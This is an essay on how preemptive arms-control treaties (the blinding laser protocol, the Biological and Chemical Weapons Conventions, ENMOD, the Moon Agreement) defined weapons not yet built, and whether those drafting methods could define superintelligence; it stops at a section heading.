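# Banning a Technology Before It Is Deployed: How Treaties Defined Unbuilt Weapons, and Whether Their Methods Can Define Superintelligence

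## What a preemptive ban is and why its object is hard to define

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that governments adopt before anyone has deployed the weapon or technology it forbids. Scholars also call this ex ante regulation. Such bans are uncommon. According to the World Economic Forum's *Should we ban weapons that don't even exist yet?* (2016), most of the progress in arms control in the late twentieth century concerned weapons that armies had already used. Negotiators in Vienna outlawed blinding lasers in October 1995. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law review article, described this as the first time in more than 100 years that states had banned the use of a specific weapon before its wide deployment.

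A preemptive ban has to describe the forbidden technology precisely enough that a government, an officer or an engineer can tell whether they are complying, even though no finished example exists yet. Drafters of a landmine ban can examine a mine and find out what sets it off, but for an unbuilt weapon they have only a forecast and perhaps a laboratory rig, and the forecast is likely to be wrong in some detail. The wording then stays fixed while engineers keep changing the technology.

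The problem is pressing again because bills and draft treaties from 2025 and 2026 attempt to define superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance across nearly all domains, before anyone has built it. Most of the experience their drafters could use comes from four older agreements: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) of 1977, the Moon Agreement of 1979 and the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons of 1995. In 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* had already proposed the laser ban as a model for a treaty against "killer robots", weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

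### Four stages of a technology

What a treaty drafter can know about a technology before it is deployed depends on how far it has been developed, so it helps to distinguish four stages.

- **Imagined:** nobody has built a working example, and drafters have only predictions of what it might do.
- **Prototype:** working examples exist in laboratories or trials, though they may look little like the eventual product.
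- **Ready to deploy:** a maker has settled the design and could produce it in quantity.
- **Deployed:** armed forces or companies have it in ordinary service, and its effects are a matter of record.

None of the four agreements banned a weapon that was purely an idea. The ban on blinding lasers came closest to the standard picture of a weapon stopped during development. Sweden first proposed it in 1973, when the weapon was little more than an idea, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. By early 1995 a Beijing company, China North Industries, was openly marketing a "laser disturber" meant to injure or dizzy an enemy's eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, warned the Vienna delegates that large-scale manufacture and export were about to begin.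 So the technology had moved through at least one stage, and arguably two, while diplomats were still discussing it.

Biological weapons already existed when the 1972 convention banned them, so Article II obliges parties to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* records that the Soviet Union maintained an enormous offensive programme after ratifying. The convention was preemptive only for agents that scientists had not yet made.

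ENMOD covered both existing and speculative techniques. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Indochina during the Vietnam War to wash out supply routes, but the treaty's negotiators also had in mind man-made earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents. In *ENMOD*, Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), two legal advisers at the ICRC, concede that in 1977 people may have thought such techniques "non-existent or imaginary", but argue that science has since caught up. Lunar mining, the subject of the Moon Agreement's most disputed article, was still only an idea in 1979. Astronauts had brought rocks home, but nobody had mined the Moon for profit.

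This matters when reasoning from these treaties to superintelligence. Nobody has built superintelligence, but companies sell AI systems that they keep making stronger. Whether superintelligence counts as "imagined" or "prototype" depends on how much weight one gives to today's systems. Campaigners like to cite the laser protocol as a precedent, but its drafters had devices to look at.

### The treaty terms

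A state becomes a **party** to a treaty when it formally consents to its obligations, either by ratifying a text it has signed or by acceding to it later. Signature alone is not enough. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)'s *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, 48 states signed ENMOD and 16 of those never ratified it, while later accessions have brought the number of parties to 78. France signed the Moon Agreement in 1980 and India in 1982, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows no ratification by either. Parties can also leave, as the same source shows Saudi Arabia did in January 2024. COPUOS, the UN's outer space committee, counted 17 parties at the start of 2025 in its *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Non-parties have no obligations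 under a treaty and generally gain nothing from it, so a state that wants ENMOD to protect its territory has to join.

A **protocol** is usually an additional agreement attached to a parent treaty, and states join it separately. The laser ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the parent convention and 111 to Protocol IV, which leaves 17 states inside the framework and outside the laser ban. (The word is also the name of some freestanding treaties, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925.)

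**Entry into force** is the date on which a treaty's obligations begin, normally after a set number of states have ratified it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, but it needed five ratifications, and Austria became the fifth state to ratify in June 1984, according to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to the UN's treaty record, almost three years after adoption. This gap is a risk for a preemptive ban because developers can keep working while parliaments deliberate.

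An **understanding** is a statement of how the parties to a treaty agree to read its words, recorded beside the treaty or at a later meeting. ENMOD applies to "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects but gives no figures for them. The figures are in an understanding that is not part of the convention. The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or any Hostile Use* (2026) gives "widespread" as an area of several hundred square kilometres.

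A **review conference** is a meeting at which the parties examine how a treaty is working and can agree on further understandings. The Biological Weapons Convention requires one every five years, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes a regularly updated document that collects the interpretations agreed so far. The 2022 conference, however, ended without a final declaration, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons*, and the next is due in 2027. ENMOD's parties, by contrast, meet only when enough of them ask to. They met in 1984 and 1992, and when the UN Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted another conference, fewer than the required ten said yes. No conference has revisited ENMOD's wording since 1992, and in that time climate engineering has gone from speculation to a subject of UN debate.

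A treaty may forbid only the use of a weapon, or it may also forbid states to develop or possess it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The 1972 convention added development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids parties to use the weapons or transfer them to anyone, but its first article does not forbid building or keeping them. ENMOD forbids only hostile use and encourages the exchange of information on peaceful uses.

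A ban on developing a technology is harder to define than a ban on using it. Investigators of a banned use can start from an act that somebody has committed with an existing device, but investigators of banned development have to recognize the technology when it is half-built, perhaps in a laboratory that has a lawful reason for most of its equipment. A ban on superintelligence would be the harder kind, because its advocates want to prevent anyone from building the system.

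| Agreement | Date (in force) | What it forbids | Stage of the technology at signature | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (1975) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention, transfer | States had already produced the weapons; newer agents only imagined | 189 (January 2026) |
| ENMOD | 1977 (1978) | Hostile use above a set size of effect | Cloud seeding already in military use; other techniques only imagined | 78 (March 2026) |
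| Moon Agreement | 1979 (1984) | Ownership of lunar resources in place; no outright ban on mining, but a duty to set up rules for it when it is about to become feasible | Imagined | 17 (January 2025) |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 (1998) | Use and transfer | Prototypes, with at least one model on the market | 111 (March 2025) |

### Covering too much and covering too little

Suppose a library that wants quiet puts up a sign in 1998 forbidding mobile phones. Twenty-five years later, the sign forbids a reader from silently looking up a word on her phone but allows the man beside her to hold a video call on his laptop. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers conduct the librarians never meant to stop, and under-inclusive because it misses conduct they would have stopped. Banning mobile phones was a reasonable way to prevent noise in 1998, but people now also use phones silently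 and make calls on laptops.

Weapons treaties can also cover too much or too little. A ban on military lasers would have covered the rangefinders and target designators that armies already relied on. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* quotes a source who said the difference between those instruments and a laser weapon lay in "the function, mission or intent", none of which an inspector could measure from the beam. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 covered too little. It banned small exploding projectiles, but British forces later adopted the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding, and it took a further declaration in 1899 to address it.

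A definition that covers too much creates opponents, because everyone with a lawful use for the technology has a reason to resist the treaty. Critics of the proposed killer-robot ban, for instance, said it would stifle legitimate work on autonomy. A definition that covers too little causes no trouble during negotiations, which may be why negotiators accept it easily. The problem appears later, when a state builds something that does the same harm but falls outside the definition.

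### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this difficulty in 1980. He argued that in a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

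*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why technologies are hard to control both early and late. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only once people build them, scale them up and adjust their habits around them. Later the effects are clear, but by then some groups have an interest in keeping the technology. For example, states agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When renewal came up in 1907, several powers had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted the restriction. Italian airmen were dropping bombs from aeroplanes by 1911.

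The same article rejects a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make every preemptive ban a mistake, because industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks, often quite well. Its most useful observation for a treaty drafter is that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. Pollutants from a novel factory process, for example, still obey familiar chemistry. Blinding lasers were unfamiliar devices, but everybody understood blindness, and the ICRC could campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Tying the definition to the harm therefore lets a drafter write about something known.

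That escape is not always available. The article's list of risks that societies have handled badly includes those with newly identified causes and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. Superintelligence is clearly a diffuse capability, and people disagree about how it might cause harm.

Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma included keeping several technical options open, limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes, and preferring decisions that people can correct. He did not think better forecasting was the answer. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. States correct a treaty through review conferences and understandings, so by that standard the 34 years without an ENMOD conference are a more serious defect than any single word in the treaty's text.

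### Five ways to write the definition

Drafters have found five main ways to avoid describing a machine they have never seen, each based on something more predictable than the machine itself. A **design-purpose test** covers only things designed for a forbidden use, such as the laser protocol's weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A **general purpose criterion** forbids everything in a class unless a permitted purpose justifies its type and quantity, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. An **effect threshold**, like ENMOD's, applies the rule only when the harm reaches a stated size, duration or severity. A **feasibility trigger**, like the Moon Agreement's for mining, starts the duties when a technology is about to become feasible. A **catch-all clause** extends a ban to future inventions that resemble the ones it names, and drafters can combine it with any of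 the other four.

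## Banning what a weapon is designed to do: the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* defines the forbidden weapon by what its makers meant it to do, and does not mention power or wavelength. Its substance is in four short articles. Article 1 forbids parties to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It covers only damage to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind corrective lenses. It also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including training their forces. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Article 4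 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to less than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart with both eyes.

The protocol does not ban development or possession, so a party can design, build and keep a blinding laser. The designers' purpose matters legally only when someone uses or transfers the weapon.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

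*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account of the negotiations by a Red Cross lawyer who took part in them. The Red Cross became involved in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Most others thought the weapons were science fiction, and the conference settled for asking governments to be careful when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

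In a 1988 opinion, available from the ICRC as *United States, Memorandum of Law*, American military lawyers argued that Sweden's failed proposals amounted to an admission that anti-personnel lasers were lawful, because nobody would need a new rule if existing law already prohibited them.

Meanwhile, ICRC staff read the specialist military press to learn whether the threat was real. Worried by what they found, they convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture such weapons on any scale and whether they would in fact blind people. The second covered the physics and medicine. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban had argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. The last was attended by 37 officials from 22 countries, acting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about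 whether existing law already covered the weapon, but the vast majority favoured a new protocol.

Governments were slower to support a ban. They had called the 1995 review conference to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press persistently to leave room on the agenda for anything else. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one. Its objection mattered because delegates expected the conference to require consensus.

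The Chinese "laser disturber" and the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) then came close to the market. The LCMS fitted onto an M16 rifle and could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thought the news helped the campaign, since ministries could no longer assume that such weapons were far off. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes. The military described them as devices for disrupting optics, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but Human Rights Watch found that all ten could apparently blind people as well. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.

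On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty. On 5 October the Army received orders to stop the LCMS programme, and delegates in Vienna finished the main wording of the protocol the same day.

### The price of agreement

The chairman of the preparatory talks had circulated a three-article draft in January. Comparing that draft with the final text shows much of what the reluctant governments obtained.

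| Subject | Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Final text, October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden weapon | Lasers "primarily designed" to blind | Lasers "specifically designed" to blind, even as one function among several |
| Blinding people with any other laser | Prohibited as a method of warfare | No express ban; parties must take feasible precautions |
| Incidental blinding | Exempt | Exempt, including when the target is optical equipment |
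| Production | Prohibited, in square brackets to mark it as unsettled | No mention |
| Transfer | No mention | Prohibited |
| Measure of blindness | None | Less than 20/200 with both eyes |

The phrase "specifically designed" came from Perry's announcement, but delegates disagreed about what it meant. The Americans said it covered a weapon for which blinding was only one function. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". Under the French reading, the ban would have missed several lasers then under development that could attack both gunsights and eyes. The ICRC's delegate urged the committee to write the American meaning into the article, which is why it covers weapons designed to blind as their sole combat function or as one of several. On this point, the bargaining made the ban wider. Nobody proposed listing the weapon's technical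 characteristics, and the ICRC advised against it, arguing that a technical description would be extremely difficult to write and would delay the protocol.

The American delegation also chose the phrase "unenhanced vision", and explained that it did so to keep systems for countering optics outside the ban. Binoculars and telescopic sights gather light, so a beam too weak to harm a naked eye can still blind someone looking through them.

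Article 2 caused the most trouble. The chairman's draft prohibited blinding people with any laser as a method of warfare. British and American delegates feared that soldiers who used ordinary rangefinders would face war crimes charges if an enemy lost his sight. Germany replied that delegates should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals, but it also offered a compromise that prohibited *ordering* the use of lasers to blind. China found this too weak, because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. A small group produced the final wording in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. It puts the duty on the state instead of the soldier and limits that duty to precautions. The reference to optical equipment in Article 3 appeared the same evening. According to Doswald-Beck, certain delegations needed it before they could accept Article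 2.

The American delegation wanted Article 4 to define blindness with a number, so that violations could be established. On the Snellen scale, a person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normally sighted person sees from 200. The Americans proposed 20/400, a stricter test that would have counted fewer victims. The ICRC brought a specialist in laser injuries, Professor Marshall, to Vienna, and he told delegates that neither figure was suitable because the scale measures blur, which is what cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended describing the disability in words. A few delegations still insisted on a figure, one of them adding that its weapons designers needed it, and the final article included both a description and a figure.

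Ten states wanted to prohibit production too. Four others refused, arguing that a production ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria argued successfully for a ban on transfer, pointing out that a party could otherwise pass the weapon to a state outside the treaty, which might then use it. Austria also proposed that parties consult one another about problems of interpretation. India strongly supported this, but the conference ran out of time for it. The protocol therefore gives the parties no procedure for settling what an inventor's purpose was, even though its ban depends on that purpose.

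### Four hard cases

The Chinese laser disturber is an easy case. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy combatants among the device's major applications, so its maker had effectively admitted that blinding was one of its combat functions. The definition is harder to apply to devices whose makers state another purpose, or to harm caused by how someone uses a lawful device.

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm a person's sight for a few seconds, for instance to stop a driver approaching a checkpoint. Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The Army Lawyer (2006), a journal for American military lawyers, gives figures for five green dazzlers the Army had reviewed. A quarter-second exposure could injure the naked eye within roughly 8 to 18 metres, depending on the model, while the dazzling effect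 reached at least 200 metres by day and 370 metres at night. For someone using binoculars or a night-vision device, the hazard zone extended to between 56 and 120 metres. The reviewers concluded that all five were lawful because they were not specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and standard use would not cause it.

Only the first of those two reasons appears in Article 1. The maker of a far more powerful model that dazzled at five kilometres and blinded at anything under 500 metres could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it was designed to dazzle. An investigator would have to check the ranges given in the manual and in training and, if soldiers were supposed to fire from within 500 metres, argue that blinding was one of the weapon's functions. Article 2 is more useful because it applies to every laser system, whatever its purpose. The Army's lawyers, for example, recommended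 calculating maximum exposure times for each dazzler and briefing its operators on them.

A rangefinder aimed at people's faces raises the opposite problem, because the device is plainly lawful but this use of it is wrong. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports that light between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres passes through the eye to the retina, and that the rangefinder on the American M1 Abrams tank works at 1,064. Suppose a tank crew deliberately sweeps it across enemy infantry. Article 1 does not apply, because nobody designed the rangefinder to blind. Article 3 does not excuse the crew, because blinding people on purpose is not incidental. The remaining rules are Article 2, which Doswald-Beck reads as ruling out any order to blind combatants, and the older general rule against unnecessary suffering. Several delegations also declared that they understood the protocol as a ban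 on blinding as a method of warfare. If the crew acted without orders, which is the case that worried China, the protocol deals with it only through the state's duty to train its soldiers and take precautions.

A soldier hit while looking through binoculars seems at first to have no protection under the protocol, because binoculars are optical equipment that enhances his vision. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War was holding a monocular rangefinder to his left eye when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly lost his sight. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser.

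Doswald-Beck argues that Article 3 does not cover firing a laser at binoculars. A laser that destroys a camera feeding a screen leaves the operator unharmed, and anyone else the beam blinds is an incidental casualty. But a beam passes through binoculars without damaging them and burns the eye behind, so a person who fires at binoculars is attacking the eye. Her reading of Article 3 is convincing, but it does not close the gap in Article 1. That article's definition still leaves out a weapon built to blind people only through magnifying lenses and harmless to the naked eye. In January 1997 the Pentagon closed this gap for American forces with a policy that also rules out weapons designed to blind people whose vision is enhanced.

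The same soldier would be an example of the last case, blindness in one eye, if his right eye was healthy. With both eyes open, he would read an eye chart almost as well as before, so he would not count as permanently blind under Article 4. A weapon designed to blind whoever it hits would still be banned, because Article 1 depends on the weapon's design and not on the individual victim. But the duty of precaution in Article 2 is narrower as a result, since it concerns only "permanent blindness" as Article 4 defines it. Someone who loses the edges of his vision but keeps a sharp centre could also pass the chart test. Delegates knew that the scale ignored field of vision, and they recorded in the conference's final declaration that a later meeting might return to the definition.

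### What happened after 1995

The first dispute over the wording began within weeks. According to Peters, an official in the US Army's legal office wrote in a preliminary analysis on 1 November 1995 that the parties had prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Nothing in Article 1 supports that limit. Perry rejected the interpretation the following May, writing that both the protocol and his department's policy prohibited using such weapons against an individual combatant.

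Peters identifies the weapon that alarmed delegates in the spring of 1995 as the ZM-87, which its maker advertised with a peak output of 15 megawatts. By 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that the company had withdrawn it from the market, and she knew of no evidence that anyone else was pursuing an anti-personnel laser.

Dazzlers, however, multiplied. Just before the protocol entered into force, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) warned that they could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise". It listed nine American programmes of concern and said that the Pentagon appeared to be modifying some weapons it had developed before 1995, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. An Army project manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* said that the LCMS had never been an anti-personnel weapon, that public stigma had ended the programme, and that some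 of its funding had gone to a successor with a low-powered laser for finding enemy optics. Both accounts could describe the same hardware, so a design-purpose test depends on what the engineers intended, and the best evidence of that is in the files of the government under suspicion.

In most publicized incidents since then, lasers have dazzled or illuminated aircrews without permanently injuring them. In May 2018 the Pentagon complained that lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two airmen aboard a C-130 transport. Australia said in February 2022 that a Chinese warship had pointed a laser at one of its patrol aircraft, and in July 2025 Germany made a similar complaint about a surveillance plane over the Red Sea. China denied all three accusations. Even if they are accurate, the protocol would probably not apply. Austria had proposed that it cover peacetime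 as well, but delegates agreed only on armed conflicts, international and internal, and none of these countries was at war with China. Nor did any of the three governments establish that the lasers were designed to blind permanently.

Membership has grown slowly. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, counted 104 parties in July 2015, nearly a third of which had joined more than five years after the protocol took effect. He listed Iran, Egypt, Indonesia and both Koreas among the militarily significant states that had not joined. UNODA counted 111 parties in March 2025, only seven more after almost a decade. The United States, whose wording the protocol adopted, joined in 2009.

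### Was the narrow wording worth it?

Critics attacked the text as soon as delegates adopted it. In November 1995 the European Parliament welcomed the agreement but regretted that it allowed production to continue and left loopholes for some blinding lasers, including those aimed at optical systems. Peters, who had attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, feared that a military could use the wording to undermine the principle behind it. Both complaints arise because the protocol protects lasers that armies already had or wanted, some of which can blind.

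Defenders answer that there would have been no protocol otherwise. Human Rights Watch itself made this point in 2015 when it argued for a ban on autonomous weapons. It recalled that Japan had sought an assurance about lasers for guidance and measurement, and that the United States had agreed to join the consensus only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optics. Sweden, the ban's first sponsor, had told other governments that it did not want to deny anyone military or civilian laser technology. Watts also attributes the protocol's adoption to the wording that spared rangefinders and target designators, and to the weapon's modest military value.

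The negotiating record supports the defenders' main point. In January, 25 countries wanted a protocol, but two of them, France and Britain, objected to the main prohibition in the chairman's broader draft, and the United States opposed any protocol. Negotiators reached consensus on the final text after adding the American definition and the exemption for optics. It is harder to say whether every concession was necessary. The optics exemption was added in a single evening, and many delegations said afterwards that they would have preferred a stricter protocol.

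In the early 1980s, British warships carried a laser "dazzle sight", which Doswald-Beck describes as the only blinding laser anyone had deployed. Given this and the case of the soldier in Kuwait, Human Rights Watch goes too far in writing that nobody has ever produced or used blinding lasers. But governments did at first observe a wider ban than the one they had signed. The stated purpose of the LCMS was to jam and suppress enemy optics, so the United States could have argued that the protocol allowed it, but the Pentagon cancelled it anyway. Doswald-Beck took this as a sign that states were following the protocol's general intent rather than its exact words, and she hoped further negotiation would be unnecessary if they continued to do so.

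## Banning by purpose instead of by list: the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention uses the general purpose criterion, which makes the ban depend on what a state wants its germs for. Its negotiators could not define the banned items by what they were designed to do, as the laser protocol does, because nobody designed the anthrax bacterium. The bacterium lives in soil, and veterinary laboratories and vaccine makers keep it for good reasons. A flask of it looks the same in a hospital as in a weapons plant.

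### The wording of Article I

In the text UNODA publishes, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store, acquire or keep certain germs, toxins and weapons. The ban covers germs and other biological agents, and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", when a party holds types or quantities of them that have "no justification" on prophylactic, protective or other peaceful grounds. A separate clause covers "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

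"Never in any circumstances" matters because many governments had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 while reserving a right to retaliate in kind against a germ attack, which requires keeping a stock of germ weapons. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, and, as the United Nations notes, chemists can also synthesize them. The words about origin stop a government from arguing that a synthetic version is not a toxin. The negotiators took "prophylactic" to mean medical work such as vaccination and diagnosis, and "protective" to mean equipment such as masks, filters and detectors. Neither word allows a state to keep germs as a deterrent.

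The clause's weak point is the phrase "no justification", which, read literally, lets a government keep a suspicious stock if it can offer any justification, however slight. The usual answer is that states must interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose, and this treaty's preamble says the parties are determined to exclude completely the possibility of biological agents or toxins being used as weapons. On that reading, a justification must account for the whole stock, so a government cannot justify a tonne of an agent by citing an experiment that needs a gram.

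The clause on weapons has no exception for peaceful purposes. Like the laser protocol, it bans equipment designed for a prohibited purpose, so it covers a bomb or sprayer designed to spread germs on an enemy but not an ordinary crop sprayer. Article I therefore combines two of the five drafting methods.

Article I leaves out research, and the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* points out that it contains no explicit prohibition on use either. The parties dealt with use in 1996, when a review conference declared that any use of germs or toxins without a peaceful purpose would breach Article I, since nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring it. Research is harder to deal with because laboratory work on a dangerous germ can go a long way before anyone could call it "development", and the treaty does not mark where research ends and development begins.

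### Why there is no list

Diplomats had been discussing chemical and biological weapons together without progress when Britain proposed, in a 1968 working paper, dealing with biological weapons first. Negotiations in Geneva then ran from 1969 to 1971, according to UNODA. Britain's draft convention of July 1969 already contained the phrase about types and quantities, and it required the peaceful justification to be "independent". It also banned use, and research aimed at producing weapons. It did not cover toxins, which the negotiators added later with American encouragement. The research ban, the ban on use and the word "independent" were gone by 5 August 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The General Assembly approved the resulting convention that December by 110 votes to none. Agreement was easier because several governments doubted that germ weapons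 had much military value.

A list of forbidden germs would have been both too broad and too narrow. Developing an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax, so a list without exceptions would have stopped the medical work that protects people from the weapon, and exceptions for medicine would have brought back the question of purpose. A list would also have gone out of date within a few years. Scientists first identified the Ebola virus in 1976, the year after the convention entered into force, and Soviet weapons scientists later worked on it. A list written in 1972 could not have named Ebola, but Article I covered it as soon as anybody wanted it for a weapon.

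The drawback of banning by purpose is that violations are harder to establish. Under Article I, an inspector has to find out why a laboratory has an agent and why it has so much, whereas a list would only require identifying the agent.

### The same bacterium, lawful and unlawful

Suppose a public health laboratory keeps a few vials of a virulent anthrax strain. Twice a year its staff grow a small amount and expose vaccinated animals to it, to check that the vaccine still works. The purpose is protective and the quantity matches the number of experiments, so the laboratory complies with Article I.

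Suppose the same government sends one of those vials to a factory. Workers grow the strain in tanks holding thousands of litres, dry it, mill it into particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and store it in drums. The bacterium is genetically identical to the one in the freezer. But vaccine makers do not need drums of virulent spores milled that finely, so the government has broken the treaty even before anyone has built a bomb to put them in.

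Most disputes would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a defence laboratory has 50 grams of dried anthrax spores and says, perhaps truthfully, that it is using them to test detectors. An investigator could not check this by examining the powder alone, and would want to know how many detectors the laboratory had tested, how much powder each test used, and why it could not have used one of the harmless relatives of anthrax that researchers often substitute.

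UN inspectors in Iraq followed this kind of reasoning in the 1990s. They learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Although the medium was legal and had an obvious civilian use, the quantity revealed the weapons programme. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made germ weapons. The Security Council had given the inspectors exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to look at a party's import records.

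### Extending the reading without changing the text

Genetic engineering had barely begun in 1972. If the treaty had listed the banned agents, each advance might have needed an amendment that every party would have had to ratify. Instead, the parties clarified what the convention covered at their review conferences. In 1986 they agreed that Article I applied to all natural or artificially created agents and to synthetic copies of toxins. In 1991 they added agents that scientists had altered. Later conferences included the components of such agents and made clear that the article applied whether the victims were people, animals or plants.

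So when American researchers assembled a working poliovirus in 2002 from DNA ordered by post, the parties did not have to decide whether a virus built from chemicals was a "biological agent". Their understandings had covered such viruses since 1986. These understandings are political commitments that do not amend the treaty, but no party has seriously argued that a genetically altered germ falls outside it. ENMOD's parties have not met since 1992 and have nothing comparable.

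Opinions differ on how much further the reading can stretch. James Revill, a specialist on the convention, told SIGNAL Media that a broad definition based on intent makes it possible to cover things that "will be very difficult to predict". *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organization, also finds the 1972 definition resilient. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the definitions are under strain because the weapon may now be a workflow rather than an object, made up of data, design software, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments, with different people holding different parts. This objection is serious because Article I forbids states to acquire agents and equipment, and a design file is neither.

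Synthetic DNA is an intermediate case. A company that sells a stretch of it has not sold a germ, though several stretches may be enough to make one. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian et al., 2026) proposes that the parties make a statement about synthetic genetic material under the convention. Like the earlier extensions, this would leave the criterion unchanged and add a new understanding beside it.

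### Chemical weapons: a criterion with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, adopted the general purpose criterion and added lists. The treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin that have almost no use outside weapons, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains substances that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

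The schedules determine what governments must declare and which sites inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit. They do not define what a chemical weapon is. Chlorine, for instance, is on no schedule because water companies use it everywhere, but it is plainly a chemical weapon when used to attack people. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital in 2017.

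The best-known test of this arrangement involved the Novichok nerve agents. Soviet chemists developed them in secret from the 1970s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s. No schedule listed the agents. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Russia denied any involvement. The general definition already covered the substance, so nobody could defend the poisoning on the grounds that it was unlisted. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight. The OPCW found that he had been poisoned with another Novichok-type agent, which was not among those the parties had just listed.

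A list on its own would therefore have failed twice in under three years. But the criterion had a weakness too, because while the Novichok agents were off the schedules, governments had no specific duty to declare the small quantities a laboratory might hold, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them. The criterion gave the world grounds to condemn the poisoning afterwards, but finding the stock beforehand would have been the inspectors' job.

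### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

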